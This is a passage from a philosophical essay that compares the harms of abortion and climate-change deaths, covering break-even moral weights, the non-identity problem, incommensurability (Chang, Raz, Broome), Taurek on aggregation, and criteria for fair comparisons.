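A 1 percent cut in American emissions for one year is about 50 million tonnes. On Bressler's high-emissions path, that prevents about 11,300 deaths by 2100, roughly as many as closing 12 or 13 average coal plants for a year. A 1 percent fall in American abortions for one year prevents 11,260 fetal deaths. The two reductions do about equal good if a fetal death counts as much as any other death, but the emissions cut does about ten times as much good if a fetal death counts for a tenth as much.

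This result is surprising because abortions worldwide outnumber climate deaths 70 to 1. It arises partly because the United States produces about an eighth of the world's emissions but has only 1.5 percent of its abortions. The rest of the explanation is that the marginal effect of emissions differs from their total effect. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and each further rise in temperature kills more people than the last, so an extra tonne today does far more damage than the average number of deaths per tonne would suggest. A 1 percent cut in the world's emissions of roughly 40 billion tonnes would prevent about 90,000 deaths, while a 1 percent fall in abortions worldwide would prevent 730,000. This makes the break-even weight 12 percent, instead of the 1.4 percent implied by the totals.

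The advantage shrinks if other countries cut their emissions too. On the 2.4 °C path, it takes more than 9,000 tonnes of emissions to cause one death, so the same American cut would prevent only about 5,400 deaths.

If avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50, preventing one climate death costs about $222,000. A campaign against abortion would match that by preventing an abortion for the same sum if an abortion counts as much as a death, or for $22,000 if it counts a tenth as much. A charity that saves a child for $5,000 is far cheaper than either. To match it, a climate project would have to avoid a tonne for about $1.13. But comparing deaths alone leaves out the other benefits of a climate project and the effects of an abortion policy on women. Bressler puts the total damage from a tonne, including lost income, at $258 on the high path.

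### Whether future victims are worse off

Many of the people whom climate change will kill have not been born yet, which raises the non-identity problem, best known from the work of Derek Parfit. A large climate policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different child. After a few generations, almost nobody alive under a strict policy would have existed under a lax one. Suppose a girl born in 2080 under the lax policy dies in a flood at 15, after a happy childhood. Under the strict policy she would never have been born, so it is hard to say that the lax policy made her worse off.

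Most people still believe that the lax policy is worse. One defense is that a future in which fewer children drown is better, whoever those children are. On that view all the deaths count in full, including the many that philosophers must leave out if they hold that a wrong has to make some particular person worse off.

The problem is more serious for WHO's projection of child deaths around 2050, and for any death after 2100, than for the older people in Bressler's total. Many of those older people are already alive or soon will be, whatever policy governments choose. Someone who dies of heat at 74 in 2100, for example, was born in 2026.

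Abortion is different because the embryo already exists. If it is the same individual as the child who would be born, preventing the abortion benefits that individual, and no non-identity problem arises. But continuing one pregnancy can prevent another. A woman who has an abortion at 20 may have a child at 28 whom she would not have had if she had continued the first pregnancy. Someone who cares about how many people live has to subtract such children from the number of lives gained by preventing abortions, even though they don't affect the loss to the embryo.

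### More people, or fewer

Simnegar's post began as a case against abortion. Simnegar argued that effective altruists who care about people in the distant future should also care about fetuses, whom Simnegar called the future people closest to us. The post recommended more support for mothers and adoption and, more controversially, proposed that donors suspend support for family planning charities until someone had reviewed their effect on the number of future people.

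A reader who worked for an organisation that had founded two such charities was puzzled, since better contraception should mean fewer abortions. Simnegar replied that the reduction in the number of future people was a stronger objection to abortion than the embryo's moral status, and that contraception also reduces that number. Simnegar gave the example of a charity whose founders expected to save 3,100 mothers' lives by preventing unintended pregnancies. If a tenth of those pregnancies would have led to a birth that no later birth replaced, 34,000 people would never live.

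In December 2022 Simnegar added a note saying the post should have focused on how charities affect population size and been titled accordingly. Simnegar also conceded that cutting funds for contraception would not count as "voluntary" abortion reduction on some reasonable definitions, and admitted to motivated reasoning on that point.

The revised argument is clearer, but it no longer applies specifically to abortion. A couple who stop at two children reduce the population as much as a couple who abort a third. The argument also depends on the premise that adding a happy person to the world is good in itself, which many people reject. Even those who accept it must account for women who continue a pregnancy and then have fewer children later. If half of them have one fewer, preventing 1,000 abortions adds only 500 people. Another reader objected that withholding contraception so that other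 people have more children treats those people as mere means. That is a serious objection to the charity proposal, but not to paying for mothers' healthcare.

Some people who worry about the climate draw the opposite conclusion, that fewer births are good because each person causes emissions. Bressler estimates that an average American's lifetime emissions, 1,276 tonnes, would cause 0.29 deaths on the high path if they all entered the air in 2020. The figure is 0.08 for an average person worldwide and less than 0.01 for an average Nigerian.

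If each of the world's 73 million abortions a year meant one fewer person with average emissions, they would prevent about 5.8 million climate deaths. That would offset the fetal deaths only for someone who gives each one less than 8 percent of the weight of a climate death. The true effect is probably smaller, because a child born now will emit most of their carbon decades from now, when energy may be cleaner, and because many abortions delay a birth without reducing the number of children a woman has. Counting descendants' emissions would make the effect larger.

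The same reasoning also discounts the value of saving lives, which most of its supporters would not want. A doctor who saves an American newborn adds the same 1,276 tonnes of emissions as a birth does, yet few people would say that the rescue does only 71 percent of the good it seems to do. Those who count emissions in favour of abortion can answer that a newborn has a claim to be saved, while an early embryo has no claim to be born. Opponents of abortion would reject that distinction, and estimates of emissions cannot resolve this disagreement.

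## When two such harms can be compared at all

The break-even weight assumes that a fetal death and a climate death can be measured on one scale. People may doubt this for any of three reasons. They may lack a unit that measures both losses, they may think that neither loss is greater and that the two are not equal, or they may believe that one loss is greater but not know which. Better data can help only with the third problem.

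### Ranking without a unit

In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) explains why two things can be ranked without a common unit of measurement. No unit measures how much a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's life, yet the achievement plainly adds more. Similarly, a gradualist can be sure that a newborn's death is worse than a six-week embryo's without knowing how many times worse.

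A donor can sometimes choose between programmes without deciding how much an abortion matters relative to a death from heat. If one programme prevents 900 abortions and 90 heat deaths, and another prevents 1,000 abortions and 100 heat deaths for the same money, the second is better for anyone who wants fewer of both.

A donor who knows only that a newborn's death is worse than an embryo's can't tell whether it is worse than the deaths of a thousand embryos, or whether a one in ten chance of preventing it is worth more than certainly saving one embryo. Answering those questions requires at least a rough estimate of how much worse the newborn's death is.

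### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a donor can fund one of two programmes. The pregnancy programme gives money to women who want to continue a pregnancy but cannot afford to, and would prevent 1,000 abortions. The heat programme opens cooling centres and would prevent 100 deaths in heatwaves that climate change makes worse. The donor wants to know which prevents the greater loss of life, and reasons as follows:

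1. Neither programme is better than the other.
2. A pregnancy programme that prevented 1,010 abortions for the same money would be better than the original one.
3. Even so, it would not be better than the heat programme.
4. If the two original programmes were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By steps 2 and 3, they are therefore not equally good.
5. So neither programme is better, and they are not equal.

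The philosopher Joseph Raz made the same argument in 1986 about choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, as Andersson and Hsieh recount in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025). Raz calls two such options incomparable.

Many people in the abortion debate would reject step 1. If embryos have full moral status, the pregnancy programme is clearly better, and if they have none, the heat programme is. The argument is mainly for people who give embryos partial status and have no exact weight in mind.

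A sceptic can also reply that one programme is better and the donor just cannot tell which. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with a choice between coffee and tea. Someone who has tasted both is the authority on which tastes better to them, and they can find that neither does, even after someone slightly improves the tea. Chang's other example is a hiring committee that concludes, after long study, that neither of two philosophers has shown more talent. A donor has no special authority on the moral weight of a fetus, so they are more like the committee, whose verdict is easier to doubt. The argument gives a gradualist a reason to suspect that the programmes are incomparable, but does not prove it.

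### What to do when neither option seems better

Raz accepts the argument and concludes that no comparison holds between such options. Elson explains in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* (2022) that, on Raz's view, reasons rule out any option that is worse than another, and the will then chooses among the rest. So the donor may fund either programme, but not a heat programme that prevents 90 deaths if one that prevents 100 costs the same.

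Chang objects that if no comparison holds, nothing can guide the choice, so the donor is not choosing for a reason. She thinks such options are "on a par", meaning that they differ in value but the difference favours neither. She counts this as a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal.

Her argument for this starts from an easy comparison. For this donor, a heat programme that saves one person is clearly worse than preventing 1,000 abortions. If the heat programme grows by one life at a time, Chang thinks no such small change can suddenly make the two impossible to compare, so a programme that saves 100 people must also be comparable with the pregnancy programme. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of the word "comparable". A similar argument would show that there are no heaps of sand, because adding one grain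 never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one.

When options are on a par, Chang thinks a person may commit to one of them and so create a new reason to choose it. For example, the donor might commit to supporting mothers in need. The donor may also "drift", choosing for an ordinary reason without committing.

John Broome argues in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that these cases are only vague. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, because there are many precise ways to draw the line. A man is definitely bald only if he is bald on all of them. Broome thinks "better" works the same way. The two gradualist rules described earlier, which gave the average American abortion a weight of 0.031 or 0.157, can serve as two precise versions of the donor's view. Preventing 1,000 abortions counts as much as preventing 31 heat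 deaths on the first rule and 157 on the second.

| Heat deaths prevented | Better programme at a weight of 0.031 | Better programme at a weight of 0.157 | Broome's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Pregnancy | Pregnancy | Pregnancy is definitely better |
| 100 | Heat | Pregnancy | Neither is definitely better |
| 200 | Heat | Heat | Heat is definitely better |

Preventing ten more abortions only shifts the range to between 31 and 159, so the middle verdict stays the same. This explains why the small improvement makes no difference, without assuming that the programmes are incomparable. Broome used to rely heavily on a general principle about comparisons, but he now accepts that it has exceptions. His main argument in the chapter is about what happens when someone makes a series of choices.

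Suppose the donor turns down a heat programme that would prevent 110 deaths and chooses the pregnancy programme. The next day, before paying, the donor switches to a heat programme that would prevent only 90. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, yet 20 more people die than if the donor had accepted the first offer. On Broome's account, the donor has made a mistake whatever the precise weight of an abortion, because the first choice is right only if an abortion counts for at least 0.11 of a heat death, and the second only if it counts for at most 0.09.

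Chang replies in the same book that this kind of switching can be rational, because hard choices leave people free to change the direction of their lives, even when doing so involves a loss. That is plausible for someone who changes careers and bears the loss, but much less so for a donor, because the loss falls on the 20 people who die.

She also objects that people can settle a vague question by decree, as when they agree to call a man bald, but a donor cannot find out which programme is better by decreeing that an abortion counts for 0.05 of a death from heat. Chang is right. Still, any fixed weight would have stopped the donor from giving up 110 lives and then settling for 90. Health planners therefore have good reason to adopt a weight and keep to it, even if they cannot prove it correct.

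### Adding losses across people

These calculations add many small losses together and compare the total with fewer large ones. The American philosopher John Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), denied that losses to different people add up in this way. He imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. If he knew none of them, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths, since each person loses only their own life. If he is right, the fact that 73 million abortions a year outnumber 250,000 climate deaths does not make abortion the greater harm, even for someone who gives embryos full moral status.

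Critics such as T. M. Scanlon start with a rescuer who can save only one of two strangers, where tossing a coin seems fair. If a third person could be saved along with one of them and the rescuer still tosses the coin, the third person's life seems to have made no difference. Taurek could answer that the third person gets an even chance like everyone else. Few people would accept that answer from a health ministry choosing between saving one patient and saving a whole town.

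Other philosophers hold that losses add up only if they are similar enough in size. Scanlon (1998) describes Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Helping him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should help him however many people are watching, because missing part of a match is too small a loss to weigh against his pain. Alex Voorhoeve (2014) developed this into a rule that a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it.

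Such a rule can reverse the ranking of abortion and climate change. At a weight of 0.031, the 5.84 billion abortions projected for 80 years count as about 180 million deaths, more than the 83 million climate deaths in Bressler's high estimate. But if a loss counts against a death only when it is at least a tenth as bad (a threshold invented for illustration), the abortions up to 13 weeks drop out, because that gradualist's rule gives each a weight below 0.04. If abortions elsewhere happen at similar stages to those in the United States, the remaining 7 percent count as about 64 million deaths, so climate change becomes the larger loss.

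The rule has its own problem, which is that it can rank three options in a circle. Enough lost legs might outweigh one death, and enough lost fingers might outweigh those legs, but no number of lost fingers outweighs a death. A rescuer who must choose among the three therefore cannot rank them by comparing two at a time. Defenders can reply that the strongest claim among all the options decides which losses count, but then adding a third option can change the ranking of the first two.

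### A duty not to kill and an aim of fewer killings

Some opponents of abortion reject this kind of calculation because they believe that nobody may deliberately kill an innocent person, whatever the result. This duty limits what each person may do, whereas an aim of minimising killings would require everyone to lower the total. Robert Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

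Suppose a doctor learns that a colleague will cancel five abortions if the doctor performs one. Anyone who counts abortion as killing and wants as few killings as possible has a reason to tell the doctor to go ahead. Someone who believes in a duty not to kill will tell the doctor to refuse, even though five embryos or fetuses will die instead of one.

The duty not to kill does not help a donor choose between a campaign against abortion and a malaria charity, because the donor kills nobody either way. Chang points out that people can compare options by how well each fulfils a duty, not only by how good the results are. By that standard, the two gifts fulfil the duty not to kill equally well. A donor who puts the campaign first must also claim that preventing killings by other people matters more than preventing other deaths. That claim is about an aim, so the donor has to ask how many killings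 the money would prevent and how much more each one counts than another death.

Legislators are in a different position, because they can take part in the act. Someone who opposes abortion may refuse to vote for public funding of it, even in a bill that would save more lives in other ways. Supporters of abortion rights can likewise argue that if it is wrong to force a woman to stay pregnant, a legislator should not vote for an abortion ban just because the same bill cuts emissions.

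Voters fall between donors and legislators. A voter who refuses to support legal abortion may be fulfilling a duty, while one who wants fewer abortions has to ask what a candidate would change.

### White's comparison with malaria and chickens

White (2025), in *How big of a problem is abortion?*, compared the slightly more than one million abortions in the United States in 2023 with about 600,000 malaria deaths worldwide. White concluded that abortion would be the bigger issue if fetuses count as people, they suffer as much as someone dying of malaria, abortions are easier to prevent than malaria, and the comparison leaves out any later suffering of the parents or the child.

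White then found that from January to November 2023, American slaughterhouses killed about 8.65 billion chickens raised for meat. That is about 8,650 for every abortion. White inferred that anyone who even argues about abortion must value a fetus 8,650 times as much as a chicken.

This inference depends on an unusual view of what makes a death bad. A reader called Jason pointed out that most people think the main harm of dying from malaria is the loss of the rest of one's life, not the suffering. Measuring the harm by lost life instead of suffering changes White's ratio enormously.

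If only suffering counts, most abortions are excluded from the comparison, because few aborted fetuses are developed enough to feel anything. If only the 1 percent of abortions at 21 weeks or later involve any suffering, there are about 865,000 chickens for each of those abortions.

Jason suggested that, if lost life counts, the life a fetus loses should be compared with the suffering of the chickens, since most of these chickens would never have existed without factory farming. If each chicken suffers for six weeks, the 8,650 chickens suffer for about 1,000 years in total, while the fetus loses the 86 years that health planners assign to a newborn. For the fetus's loss to be the greater harm, each lost year of human life would have to outweigh only about 12 years of chicken suffering.

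White also had no evidence about which problem is easier to reduce, but guessed that preventing abortions would be easier because several American states had already banned them. Another reader guessed the opposite, since people already want to avoid malaria and only need the means, while preventing an abortion requires changing someone's mind or the law. A third, Larks, noted that people may argue about something without thinking it the most important problem. Even if chickens are the larger problem, an hour spent on abortion could do more good if it changes more than an hour spent on chickens would.

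In August 2025 White added a note admitting that the method was not rigorous enough to support the post's claims. White still valued the calculation as a prompt for thinking about moral weights, and it does work that way, because readers have to say how much they think a chicken or a fetus counts.

### Five conditions for a comparison

The gaps in White's estimate are common in rankings of abortion against other harms. A comparison that avoids them has to meet five conditions.

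1. **One question.** Chang argues that one thing is always better than another in some respect, such as creativity or goodness as a career. A ranking has to keep to one respect, such as the wrongness of the act or the total harm.
2. **One baseline.** Both figures must cover the same territory and period, and each needs a realistic alternative. Counting every abortion as a lost birth, for example, ignores the pregnancies that would have miscarried.
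3. **One stated view of status.** Someone who counts aborted embryos as people must also count embryos that die naturally.
4. **The same treatment of future people.** If the later children of an aborted fetus count, so do the later children of a girl who dies in a flood.
5. **Effects of the same decision.** A donor needs to know what the same sum would do in each case, including what it would do to women.

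Few of the rankings described earlier meet all five.

| Ranking | One question | One baseline | Stated status | Future people treated alike | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bishops, 2019 | No | No | Yes | Not considered | No |
| McElroy | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Christian Today | Yes | Partly | Implied | Yes | No |
| Miller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *A Case for Voluntary Abortion Reduction* | No | Yes | No | No | No |
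| White | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Cuts of 1 percent in US emissions and abortions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Phillips and Millum on syphilis screening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In one answer, the bishops addressed both how wrong abortion is and how often it happens. McElroy's two figures cover different territories, and the figures in Christian Today cover different years.

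In *A Case for Voluntary Abortion Reduction*, Simnegar compared the number of abortions with deaths from malaria and cancer, then appealed to the value of future people. A child who dies of malaria might also have had children and grandchildren, but the comparison omits these descendants.

Among those who put abortion first, Miller comes closest to a complete comparison, lacking only an estimate of the cost of preventing an abortion. The comparison of 1 percent cuts also leaves out cost, and cutting American emissions by 1 percent may cost far more or far less than reducing abortions by 1 percent.

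Phillips and Millum could meet all five conditions because they looked at the costs and effects of a single programme, but they left abortion out. To make a similar comparison for the pregnancy programme, a donor would need to know how many of the women would have had an abortion without the money, how many of their pregnancies would end in a birth, and how the women fared.
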